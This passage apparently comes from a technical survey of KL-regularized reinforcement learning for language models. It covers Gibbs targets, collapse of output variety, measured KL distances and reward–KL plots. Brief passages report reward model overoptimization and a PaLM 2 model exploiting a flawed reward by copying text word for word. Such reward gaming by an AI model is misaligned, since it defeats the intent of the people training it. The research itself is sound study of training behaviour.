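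Writing order is a large part of the difficulty. A program can easily produce a number followed by its prime factors by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a language model that must write the number first would then have to factor it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that, if factoring is hard, the output of any efficient language model is at a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from this distribution once the texts are long enough. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues prove more generally, in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026), that for any function that is easy to compute and hard to invert, the output followed by the input is hard to generate from left to right. Their result covers even models that can sample the next token but cannot calculate its probability. Lin and colleagues point out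 that a model can get around this obstacle by writing hidden text first. This helps when the model is free to choose the problem, but if the prompt fixes the problem, the model still has to solve it.

This computational obstacle appears when $\beta$ is so small that the Gibbs target solves problems that the reference policy almost never solves. With rewards of 0 and 1, $Z(s)$ always lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$. A program could estimate it by sampling continuations from the reference policy, in time that grows with $e^{1/\beta}$ but only polynomially with length. For a formula with 100 variables and one solution, and a reference policy that guesses at random, the target at $\beta=0.1$ finds the solution with a probability of about $10^{-26}$, so it hardly differs from the reference and is easy to approximate. The target solves the formula half the time only when $\beta$ falls to 0.014.

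The theorems also describe worst cases. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that conditioning stays tractable when both the model and the constraint need only bounded memory, because a program can then track both together. None of the results establishes what a policy learns when it can't reach its target. It might make mistakes while keeping its outputs varied, or produce correct outputs with less variety.

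### Keeping the variety and filtering out the mistakes

A simple constraint can show why the target is hard for a language model to match. Suppose a text starts with A or B with equal probability, and the reference policy continues with a forbidden word 90% of the time after A and never after B. Blocking the word only when it comes up leaves A and B equally likely. The filtered model starts with A only 9% of the time, because most texts that start with A contain the forbidden word. To match it, the language model has to choose A less often at the start, before the forbidden word can come up.

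Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, accepts that the trained model will make mistakes. It trains a model to approximate the filtered model, then samples from it until a response passes the check. They prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{filtered}\,\|\,\text{trained})=\mathrm{KL}(\text{filtered}\,\|\,\text{accepted})-\log(\text{acceptance rate})$$

where "accepted" is the distribution of the responses that pass. The first term on the right measures lost or distorted variety among correct responses, and the second measures wrong answers. Reducing the forward KL on the left limits both.

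In one experiment, Gemma-2B had to generate 30-token texts containing "amazing", a word that appears in 0.23% of its unprompted texts. Training with distributional policy gradients, starting from a version prompted to use the word, raised the acceptance rate to 41.6%, so the second term fell from 6.1 to 0.9 nats. The accepted texts were nearly as varied as true samples from the filtered model, scoring 0.040 against 0.032 on a measure of shared five-word phrases, where lower means more varied. Prompting without training also produced many acceptable texts, but they scored 0.156 and tended to put "amazing" near the beginning. In a second task, writing happy endings for stories with sad openings, GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.5% to 30.6%.

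The trained Gemma model still failed the check more than half the time, which shows that a policy can fail to match the filtered model without collapsing. The policy class may still contain that target, since training used a limited number of samples.

### Dymetman's bigram experiment

When $\beta$ is small, KL-penalized training can push an imperfect policy toward less variety. The objective compares two policies by weighing their difference in accuracy against $\beta$ times their difference in KL divergence from the reference. As $\beta$ falls, any gain in accuracy eventually outweighs any loss of variety. In the five-response example, Dymetman considers one policy that is right 93% of the time and gives the correct answers in the correct proportions. Another policy, (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Their total variation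 distances from the filtered model are 0.07 and 0.54, respectively. Below a $\beta$ of about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective. The filtered model would score higher than both, but training can't reach it if the policy class doesn't include it.

Dymetman's experiment with three-token sequences tests this case. Each token is 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its last token repeats its first, as in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The reference policy conditions each token on all earlier ones, using randomly generated probabilities, and is correct about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, which conditions only on the previous token, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first. It would need only one more token of memory to do this, so computational hardness plays no part here.

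With so few sequences, Dymetman could compute the objective and its gradient exactly. Each run took 8,000 steps of gradient ascent, starting from the reference policy's probabilities.

| $1/\beta$ | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000: 37%, with the rest spread over many others |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000: 97%, 020: 1.7%, 010: 0.5% |
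| 20 | 0.06 | 000: 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

With a strong penalty, the entropy was about 3.1 nats, close to the reference policy's. The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0 nats. At $1/\beta=10$, the Gibbs target is within 0.0001 of the filtered model in total variation and spreads over all nine correct sequences, so the collapse does not come from the target.

With the weakest penalties, the trained policy's total variation distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, but Dymetman found another bigram policy at 0.37. The bigram policy closest to the filtered model in forward KL is wrong too often to be optimal under a KL-penalized objective with a small $\beta$. Total variation was misleading at intermediate penalties. As the penalty weakened, it fell at first because the policy produced fewer wrong answers, and rose later. The forward KL rose throughout because it reflected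 the neglected correct sequences from the start.

Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random reference policies. At $1/\beta=50$, the trained policies were correct 99.6% of the time on average. Their mean distance from the filtered model was 0.70, although 0.36 was achievable. Their mean entropy was 0.23 nats with a standard deviation of 0.27, so some of them kept more than one sequence.

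### How much of the collapse the policy class explains

Dymetman attributes the collapse to the missing memory, but the published figures allow a more detailed breakdown. A bigram policy that is always correct must end each sequence with a token determined by the middle one. Each middle token can then go with only one first token, so such a policy can produce at most three sequences. The policy class therefore forces a tradeoff between accuracy and variety, and a weak penalty favours accuracy, which accounts for the fall from nine sequences to three.

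It doesn't explain the fall from three to one. Among policies restricted to a given set of correct sequences, the best has a KL divergence of minus the log of the set's reference probability, so the best policy on a larger set always scores higher. The filtered model gives 000 about 33% of its probability and the three repeated sequences together about 51%. The values in the table follow from these shares and the reference policy's 35% accuracy.

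| Policy | Available to a bigram model | KL from reference | Objective at $\beta=0.1$ | Distance from filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | No | 1.05 | 0.895 | 0 |
| 000, 111 and 222 in the reference's proportions | Yes, as a limit | 1.72 | 0.828 | 0.49 |
| Only 000 | Yes, as a limit | 2.16 | 0.784 | 0.67 |

At $1/\beta=5$, training produced a policy close to the one in the middle row. The sequence 000 had 65% of the three sequences' combined probability, the same share as in the reference policy. At $1/\beta=10$, training ended near the policy in the bottom row, though the same model can represent a policy that scores 0.044 higher. Better training of the bigram model on this objective could not have prevented the loss of the first six sequences, but it could have kept the last two.

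### When the class contains the target

In Dymetman's second experiment, the policy conditioned on both earlier tokens, so it could represent every Gibbs target. It still collapsed at a small $\beta$ under exact gradient ascent from the reference policy. This seems to contradict the theorems that softmax policy gradient with a penalty converges to the target at an exponential rate.

The two results are compatible. With a separate parameter for every token in every context, the gradient can be zero only if the adjusted rewards of the possible last tokens are equal in each context. The same must then hold for the middle token and for the first. Only the Gibbs target meets all these conditions, so the collapsed policy slows training but is not a false optimum. Convergence theorems show that training will eventually leave the collapsed policy, but their constants depend on the lowest probabilities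 reached during training.

A smaller case shows how slow the recovery can be. Suppose two correct answers have target probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, each has its own parameter, and early training has already made wrong answers negligible. If $L$ is the log odds between the two answers, exact gradient ascent changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=-2\beta\,p_1p_2\,(L-\log 4)$$

Recovery is slow because both $\beta$ and the rarer answer's probability are small. If early training has cut that probability to 0.001, raising it back to 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.1 takes about 12,000 steps at $\beta=0.1$ and 120,000 at $\beta=0.01$. A run of 8,000 steps would end before this recovery, so the collapse would look permanent.

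The collapse happens early in training because the reward then dominates the gradient. The policy quickly shifts probability to whichever correct sequences are easiest to make more likely, and the penalty is too weak to preserve their relative proportions. The formulas for the target suggest why training collapsed much less when it started from the solution for a moderate $\beta$. With a reference policy that is right 35% of the time, the target at $\beta=0.2$ is already right 98.8% of the time and has the correct proportions. Reaching the target for any smaller $\beta$ then requires moving at most 1.2% of the probability, so large, rapid shifts that would distort the proportions are less likely.

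### From 27 sequences to a language model

Dymetman's second experiment is an exact counterexample to the claim that a varied target and a sufficiently expressive model guarantee a varied result. GX-Chen and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that minimizing reverse KL always produces collapse. When the policy could represent the target, minimizing either forward or reverse KL recovered a distribution with several separate peaks.

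Small problems are much weaker evidence about which cause matters most in practice. A transformer can use every earlier token, so it doesn't share the bigram model's limitation, and any limits on what it can represent will be subtler. Exact gradients also leave out sampling, which can eliminate a rare answer altogether. Shared weights can have the opposite effect, since training on one solution can keep similar ones from disappearing. The speeds don't carry over either, because a language model's response may start with a probability of $10^{-100}$ instead of one in 27.

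The division into causes does suggest an experiment on a real model. For prompts that the reference policy solves fairly often, rejection sampling gives exact samples from the filtered model. One could fine-tune the model on many of these samples, then continue with KL-penalized reinforcement learning at a small $\beta$. If the fine-tuned model is both accurate and varied on those prompts, and remains so during reinforcement learning, then the policy class contains something close to the target, and an ordinary run that collapses has lost its variety during training. If the fine-tuned model is at first varied but often wrong, and reinforcement learning then makes it more accurate but less varied, it is behaving like the bigram model.

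## Measured distance from the target in language models

Dymetman could compute the Gibbs target exactly because there were only 27 possible sequences. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 tokens, too many to sum when computing $Z$. Measuring the forward KL also requires samples from the target, which may be extremely rare among samples from the reference. Zhao and colleagues overcame both obstacles for short texts and small models, and measured how far PPO and a distributional policy gradient ended from their targets. For larger models, the evidence is indirect and comes from plots of reward against KL divergence and from the log ratio of policy to reference.

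### Bounds on log Z

One can estimate $Z$ by drawing $K$ responses from a proposal $q$ that covers the target, giving each the weight $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}/q(y)$, and averaging the weights to get $\hat Z$. This estimate is unbiased, but by Jensen's inequality its logarithm is too low on average. Averaging $\log\hat Z$ over repeated runs therefore gives a lower bound on $\log Z$.

An exact sample from the target makes an upper bound possible. Put it in place of one of the $K$ draws and compute $\log\hat Z$ as before. Sets of responses with a high $\hat Z$ now come up more often, in proportion to $\hat Z$, so the average becomes

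$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{\hat Z}{Z}\,\log\hat Z\right]\ \ge\ \log Z$$

In the three-response example at $\beta=1$, with the reference as the proposal, one draw gives a lower bound of 0.700 and an upper bound of 1.350 on the true value of 1.027. Two draws give 0.837 and 1.205, and with 16 draws the bounds are about 0.05 apart.

The difference between the bounds also limits the error of the sampling procedure. If we pick one of the $K$ responses with probability proportional to its weight, the forward and reverse KL between the resulting distribution and the target add up to at most the difference between the bounds.

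A simple proposal would need far too many draws for real text. Zhao and colleagues use *twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, which generates $K$ texts in parallel, one token at a time. A network called a twist function estimates how promising each unfinished text is. After each token, the algorithm weights every text by the change in this estimate and can then copy promising texts over unpromising ones. The product of the average weights from all the steps is an unbiased estimate of $Z$, however bad the twist function is, because the last step uses the true reward. The bounds therefore remain valid with a bad twist function, although they are wider.

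The ideal twist function is $Z(s)$ from the target's next-token formula. With it, the algorithm could sample every token from the target's next-token distribution. Each finished text would then have a total weight of exactly $Z$, and the bounds would be equal even at $K=1$.

Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. The target was the model's distribution over 10-token texts, conditioned on a classifier being more than 99% sure that the text was toxic. Finding one such text by rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Ordinary importance sampling from the base model usually found none, so its lower bound was far too low. When the twist function guided the choice of tokens, the bounds were tight with orders of magnitude fewer samples.

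The upper bound still requires an exact sample from the target, and there are two ways to get one. If the reward is the log probability of a label and $\beta=1$, accepting each text with that probability gives exact samples. If the condition is something the model itself can generate, exact samples take no extra work. For example, if the model writes 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample of how it would begin a text that continues with the last 10.

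### PPO and the distributional policy gradient

The main experiment covers three tasks. For toxicity, TinyStories continues "Once upon a time, there was a" with 20 tokens. For sentiment, GPT-2 Medium continues "I bought this" with 10 tokens that should read like a one-star review. In both, the reward is a classifier's log probability for the label and $\beta=1$, so the Gibbs target is the base model conditioned on the label. For infilling, TinyStories must write 15 tokens that lead into 10 given tokens, and the results are averaged over 2,000 different endings.

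The table gives the two KL divergences to the target in nats, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs. The contrastive method trains a twist function and uses it to adjust the base model's token probabilities.

| Task | Direction | PPO | Distributional policy gradient | Contrastive twist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Reverse | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 1.09 ± 0.05 | 1.11 ± 0.05 |
| | Forward | 1.32 ± 0.04 | 1.12 ± 0.03 | 1.07 ± 0.02 |
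| Sentiment | Reverse | 1.04 ± 0.31 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.03 |
| | Forward | 0.87 ± 0.20 | 0.57 ± 0.01 | 0.47 ± 0.01 |
| Infilling | Reverse | 19.37 ± 0.41 | 13.27 ± 0.44 | 23.93 ± 0.34 |
| | Forward | 14.07 ± 0.50 | 4.90 ± 0.03 | 8.87 ± 0.05 |

None of the three methods reached the target on any task. On toxicity, PPO had the lowest reverse KL, which is the divergence it minimizes, but the highest forward KL. On sentiment, PPO had the highest KL in both directions, although its runs varied a lot.

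The comparison also shows that the policy class can't explain all of PPO's distance. Within each task, every method trained the same kind of network, whose output adjusts the base model's token probabilities. On sentiment, the contrastive policy's reverse KL was 0.55, so PPO's network could represent a policy about half a nat closer to the target than the one PPO found. On infilling, the distributional policy gradient found a policy 6.1 nats closer in reverse KL. At $\beta=1$, these differences equal the differences in the objective PPO was maximizing. The infilling comparison is less even because the distributional method trained on exact target samples, which PPO can't use.

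Sample quality matters a good deal. Zhao and colleagues also trained the distributional method on toxicity with exact target samples, reaching a reverse KL of 1.51 nats and a forward KL of 1.50, compared with 2.35 and 2.48 for the same number of approximate samples. The run in the table used approximate samples but trained for longer, which brought both divergences down to about 1.1. Much of the distance in the equal-sample comparison therefore came from finite training.

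An error in the estimate of $\log Z$ would raise every reverse KL and lower every forward KL in a task by the same amount, or the other way round, so it would not change the ranking of the methods. It also cancels when we add the two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)=\tfrac1\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[R_\pi(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R_\pi(y)]\right)$$

With exact samples from the target, one can measure this sum without knowing $Z$. For PPO, it is 2.3 nats on toxicity, 1.9 on sentiment and 33.4 on infilling. For the distributional policy gradient, it is 2.2, 1.3 and 18.2 nats, respectively.

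### How large these distances are

A reverse KL of 0.98 nats means that PPO's toxic stories are typically 2.7 times as likely under PPO's policy as under the target. A forward KL of 1.32 nats means that stories from the target are typically 3.7 times as likely under the target as under PPO's policy. Averaged over 20 tokens, both errors are small, at about 0.05 and 0.07 nats per token.

Forward KL is an average, so a moderate value doesn't prove that every kind of response has survived. If almost all of the 1.32 nats came from one group of stories that holds a tenth of the target's probability, PPO could have reduced that group's probability to less than one in ten million. A forward KL of 1.32 nats does rule out a collapse onto a few responses. A group with half of the target's probability must still have at least 1.8% under PPO's policy.

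The distances are much larger for infilling than for the other two tasks. A text from the target is typically about 130 times too rare under the distributional policy and 1.3 million times too rare under the PPO policy. One reason is that a single ill-fitting word just before the given ending makes that ending extremely improbable, which adds many nats to the distance. Another is that one network has to match a different target for every ending. Ordinary fine-tuning resembles infilling in this respect, since one model handles many prompts, while the other two tasks have a single prompt each.

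Long outputs are only part of the difficulty. Zhao and colleagues repeated the infilling experiment with only two tokens to generate, followed by one given token. The distributional policy gradient came within 0.16 nats of the target in reverse KL and 0.14 in forward KL. PPO remained 0.52 and 1.09 nats away, so it still gave the target's responses too little probability.

These numbers may not hold for a modern chat model. The models were small, the responses were at most 20 tokens long, and $\beta$ was 1, which kept the targets fairly close to the base model. The runs trained an added network and left the base model's weights unchanged. The published comparison also omits the untrained model, so it doesn't show by what fraction training reduced the distance to the target.

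Exact samples become scarcer as the reward divided by $\beta$ grows. Zhao and colleagues give no upper bound for targets that raise the classifier's probability to a power such as 10, which corresponds to $\beta=0.1$, because they had no exact samples. Rejection sampling would still be exact for these targets, but it would accept far fewer texts. A preference-trained model can be much further from its reference. The closest of the summarization models that Song and colleagues trained was 27 nats away, and a target at that distance would take at least 500 billion draws per exact sample. Rejection sampling therefore allows this measurement mainly when the target is near the reference.

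Without exact samples, the lower bound on $\log Z$ still gives a lower bound on the reverse KL. This can prove that a policy differs from the target, but not that it matches it. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) estimated distances to a target on harder tasks, including writing Python and database queries, in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. The target was a language model's distribution reweighted by checks such as whether the code runs. They found that the most accurate methods were also the closest to the target in KL divergence. These methods sample from a model without changing it, so the result shows that such a target can be worth approximating, but not that training reaches it.

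### Reward–KL plots

The usual check on larger models plots a policy's expected reward against its KL divergence from the reference. The *reward–KL frontier* is the highest reward possible at each divergence, and every point on it belongs to a Gibbs target. Suppose a policy has expected reward $\rho$, and the Gibbs target with the same divergence from the reference has expected reward $\rho^*$ and penalty strength $\beta$. The penalties cancel in the gap identity, which *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) also proves for averages over prompts, and leave

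$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\frac{\rho^*-\rho}{\beta}$$

The policy's vertical distance below the frontier, divided by $\beta$, is its reverse KL to the Gibbs target at the same divergence. In the three-response example, the policy that never gives the first response has a reward of 1.644 at 0.814 nats. The Gibbs target at that divergence has $\beta=0.55$ and a reward of 1.711. On the plot, the missing response would appear only as a reward gap of 0.067.

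The highest reward a language model can achieve at a given KL divergence is unknown. A curve through trained policies shows only what those methods achieved, and a better method might achieve higher reward at the same divergence. Each policy's measured divergence is also an estimate, because computing the divergence between two arbitrary language models is hard, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes.

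The slope of the curve of reward against KL divergence is a partial test of whether policies reach their Gibbs targets. At each target, the frontier rises by $\beta$ units of reward per nat of KL divergence. If a developer trains with several penalty strengths and the slope of the resulting curve doesn't match the $\beta$ used at each point, the policies have missed their targets. Matching slopes would not prove that the policies reached them, because the best policies in a limited class also produce a curve with slope $\beta$.

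In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared reinforcement learning (PPO) with best-of-n on models from the GPT-3 family. A reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled comparisons in place of human judges. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels and supplied the reward. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise either the proxy's score or the 6-billion-parameter model's score.

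Best-of-n can't lie above the frontier for the proxy reward, so the PPO policies, which lie well below best-of-n, must also lie well below the frontier. They were therefore not the Gibbs target for that reward at any $\beta$. Gao and colleagues computed best-of-n's divergence with the usual formula, which gives an upper bound, so the true gap between best-of-n and PPO may be larger.

These runs had no KL penalty, so PPO had no set Gibbs target to reach, but they bear on whether it ends at the Gibbs target for some $\beta$ anyway. If PPO had behaved like mirror ascent, it would have stayed on the frontier and matched or beaten best-of-n at every divergence. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL divergence without improving the reward. PPO limits these changes only relative to a recent policy, so they can add up over many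 steps.

In the runs where Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the policy earned more proxy reward at a given divergence, moving closer to the Gibbs target for that flawed reward. Its score from the 6-billion-parameter judge at the same divergence did not improve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compares PPO with a method that uses least squares to fit each token's expected future reward, including the KL penalty. The policy is part of the fitted formula, so fitting the values also trains the policy. The experiments used Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts and reply in dialogues, with a range of penalty strengths. The two methods' reward–KL curves were very similar, and most of the differences looked like noise.

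This comparison does not show that either method reached the frontier, because two methods this closely related could easily fall short by the same amount. Both started from the same model, used the same reward models and inherited the same default settings. The paper also proves that the new method's updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO. A more informative comparison would add best-of-n to the plot, at least at low divergences. If best-of-n lay above both curves, neither method would be on the frontier.

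In the same experiments, GPT-4o mini, acting as the judge, preferred the new method's responses at every penalty strength on both tasks, which hints that the policies differ. Two policies that have reached the Gibbs target for the same reward and $\beta$ are the same distribution, so neither could win more than half the comparisons in the long run. If the preference is real, at least one method missed the target. The evidence is weak, because each comparison used only 32 prompts and the confidence intervals were wide.

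Similar average rewards are weak evidence that two policies treat rare responses alike. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The completions were short enough to calculate the total probability of those with words from a list of mostly swear words. PPO reduced this probability quickly and then hardly at all, because the model now seldom sampled such completions. A method that deliberately sought them out reduced the probability much further, with nearly the same average reward. The main runs had no KL penalty, so neither policy had a Gibbs target.

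### Growth with the square root of the divergence

Near the reference, the square-root growth of reward that Bai and colleagues reported is weak evidence that a policy is on the frontier, because almost any smooth path produces it. Further away, the pattern might seem more informative, because for one kind of reward the Gibbs targets follow it exactly. If the rewards of the reference policy's responses to a prompt have a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the Gibbs target raises the mean reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

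$$\text{gain in reward}=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

at any distance. But policies below the frontier can produce a line that looks just as straight. With normal rewards, best-of-n gets between 91% and 94% of this gain for every $n$ from 2 to 1,000, so its plot is almost straight, although best-of-n is never on the frontier.

The slope of the line is more informative than its straightness. A developer could measure $\sigma$ among the reference policy's responses to each prompt, average $\sigma^2$ over prompts, and compare the observed gain with the formula. If the rewards are roughly normal, a run that gains only half the predicted amount is far from the frontier. If high rewards are more common than in a normal distribution, the true frontier is higher and the run is even further from it.

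Gao and colleagues also found that proxy rewards eventually grew about linearly in $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, for both PPO and best-of-n. They could not fit these curves well, however, and a straight line failed for best-of-n. The score from the larger judge behaved more regularly. With fitted constants $a$ and $b$, it followed

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d\,(a-b\log d)\ \text{ for PPO}$$

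Both formulas rise at first and fall once the policy exploits errors in the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, then used it to predict the results at $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats from the reference. The second formula can't be right very close to the reference, because its slope there is infinite.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and related methods, which fit preference data directly, when GPT-4's preferences replace the judge's score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. It fits both PPO without a penalty and these direct methods even though their optima differ, so a good fit doesn't show which distribution a policy is approaching.

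### The log ratio as a reward

A more specific test uses the log ratio of policy to reference, which equals $r(y)/\beta-\log Z$ at the Gibbs target. If the policy has reached the target, a plot of the log ratios of many responses to one prompt against their rewards should be a line with slope $1/\beta$. This plot is a graphical version of the adjusted-reward test, and it separates two kinds of error. Scatter around the line means that training changed the odds between responses with equal rewards. A wrong slope with little scatter means that the policy is close to a Gibbs target for a different penalty strength.

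A high correlation between log ratio and reward does not show that a policy has reached the optimum. In the three-response example at $\beta=1$, IPO's optimum gives log ratios of −0.158, 0.055 and 0.247 to responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The correlation is above 0.999, but the slope is 0.20 instead of the 1 expected at the KL-regularized optimum, so the policy has moved in the right direction but covered only a fifth of the distance in log odds.

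With right-or-wrong rewards, the plot has only two columns of points. Each column should have no spread, and the average log ratio should be $1/\beta$ higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Zhang and Zhang's diagnostics are a check of this kind, and their models failed it because the log ratios were far too small for $\beta=0.01$.

As in the log-odds test, the responses should not all come from the policy. Each prompt has its own $Z$, so pooling prompts without subtracting each prompt's average would mix differences in prompt difficulty with differences in log ratio.

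### Interpolating instead of retraining

A related test needs no rewards at all. If one run has reached its target at penalty strength $\beta$, we can calculate the target for any other strength. Dividing $\beta$ by $\lambda$ multiplies every log ratio by $\lambda$, apart from a constant for each prompt:

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi^*_{\beta}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

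In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) use this formula to try out penalty strengths without retraining. The formula gives the reference model at $\lambda=0$ and the trained model at $\lambda=1$, and above 1 it extrapolates to a weaker penalty.

Normalizing over whole responses is infeasible, so they apply the formula to each token by mixing the two models' scores for the next token in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. This is an approximation even if the trained model matches its target exactly. In the version of the example where the second and third responses share the first token B, applying the token-level method with $\lambda=2$ to the target for $\beta=1$ gives (0.045, 0.161, 0.794), while the true target for $\beta=0.5$ is (0.037, 0.163, 0.801). The error comes from the first token, whose correct probability depends on a soft value that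 doesn't scale in proportion to $\lambda$.

Liu and colleagues compared the interpolated models with models trained from scratch at the corresponding penalty. In the first experiment, they trained T5-small on news summarization using PPO at $\beta=0.1$. The reward was 0 if the summary was between 40 and 50 tokens long and −1 otherwise. As $\lambda$ varied, the interpolated and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths.

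The second experiment trained T5-Large to summarize Reddit posts using a learned reward, again starting from $\beta=0.1$. The researchers tried six values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10, corresponding to penalties from 0.2 to 0.01, and had PaLM 2 compare summaries of 1,000 posts. The interpolated models' win rates generally agreed with those of the retrained models, even in the extrapolated cases. Both sets of win rates showed that a penalty weaker than 0.1 would have produced better summaries.

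This agreement would be expected if every run had reached its target, but it has other explanations. Below $\lambda=1$, agreement is easy to achieve because the interpolated model lies between the reference and a model that already works. Agreement in the extrapolated cases is harder to achieve and is stronger evidence. Even in those cases, the comparison covers only reward, length and win rate, and many different distributions have the same values for all three. Liu and colleagues don't expect the two distributions to match perfectly.

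The test also can't detect an error that scales with $1/\beta$. Suppose training always behaves as if the reward were some other function $s(y)$, for example because the code caps high rewards. Every run then ends at $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$, renormalized, and interpolation predicts retraining perfectly, although no run has reached the intended target. The length experiment would allow an absolute check, which comparing an interpolated model with a retrained one does not provide. If the starting model wrote summaries of the right length 10% of the time, the Gibbs target at $\beta=0.1$ would do so 99.96% of the time.

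Liu and colleagues also found problems at large values of $\lambda$. When they interpolated Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO, its text lost coherence. A PaLM 2 model that was meant to rewrite lists of arguments as prose instead copied the arguments word for word and added stray symbols. They interpret the copying as exploitation of the reward, which would occur even in the true Gibbs target if the reward were flawed. But extrapolation also magnifies errors in the log ratio. If training has left a response's log ratio 0.5 nats too high, the error is 5 nats at $\lambda=10$, which makes the response about 150 times too likely relative to the others.

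*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a model to match the interpolated token probabilities, which avoids running two models for every response. It then repeats the process with the new model in place of the old one. Each repetition uses the latest log ratio and no new reward, so errors from the first round of training can carry over uncorrected.

A stricter version of the interpolation test would compare probabilities directly. It would compute the log odds for the same pairs of responses under the reference and under two models trained at $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$. If both models reached their targets, the change in log odds from the reference would be exactly twice as large at $\beta=0.05$ for every pair. Scoring whole responses avoids the token-level approximation, and the calculation needs neither $Z$ nor samples from the target. Pairs of responses with equal reward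 give the clearest test. Both models should leave their odds unchanged, and a shift that appears in only one run must come from training.

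## Diversity and calibration of post-trained models

Outsiders usually can't calculate the Gibbs target for a finished chat model, because its developer keeps the reward and the reference policy private. They can still measure how varied the model's answers are, how many problems it solves given repeated tries, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. These measurements are evidence of whether the model reached the target only if a policy at the target would behave differently from one that missed it.

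### Variety after training on human feedback

According to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produced less varied outputs than models trained only with supervised fine-tuning. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) cites three studies from 2025 that also found less variety after post-training.

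This loss of diversity can't show whether training reached the optimum, because the optimum itself can be concentrated on a few answers when the reward is learned and the KL penalty is weak. A comparison of a finished model with its pretrained version is even harder to interpret, because supervised fine-tuning happens between the two and can itself narrow the range of answers.

### Collapse to a default answer

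Dierking and colleagues studied questions with only two answers, which makes the target much easier to work out. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question's two answers express opposite sides of one of six cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each value, they trained one copy of a model toward each side. They used 1,417 questions for training and kept 1,536 for testing, including all questions about work and family.

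*Default collapse* is the share of test questions on which the model, given a neutral prompt, gives the trained side's answer the higher probability. *Steerability* is the share on which it follows an instruction to answer from either side. *Recognition* is the share on which it identifies the answer that matches a description of either side. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1, averaged over 12 runs. The last column shows the results after extra training on recognition questions only.

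| Measure | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default collapse | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Training used only multiple-choice questions, but the effects carried over to free text. On a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced, the model's default score moved from 4.0 to 6.1, toward the trained side. When told to argue for the opposite side, the model still leaned toward that side, but its score fell from 6.3 to 5.1.

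RLHF on the same model gave a default collapse of 52% at $\beta=0.2$, 69% at $\beta=0.05$ and 92% at $\beta=0.001$. Dierking and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty strength, so their value for the last run is 1,000. When they trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, default collapse was nearly complete at every penalty strength, but steerability was above 80% at $\beta=2$ and below 25% at $\beta=0.05$. All the DPO labels for a question were for the same side, so $\beta$ did not set a finite target.

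The published figures for the RLHF runs allow a rough check against the target. At $\beta=0.001$, a reward difference of only 0.08 multiplies the odds by $e^{80}$, so the target nearly always gives the higher-scoring answer. The reward models trained on unanimous labels favoured the trained side on about 97% of test questions, and the policies did so on 92%. When a quarter of the labels favoured the other side, the figures were 96% and 93%. With a 55/45 split, they were about 66% and 70%, although the reward differences were so small that the reference model's preferences also mattered. So this collapse is close to what a policy at its target would show, although the check covers only which answer is more likely, not by how much.

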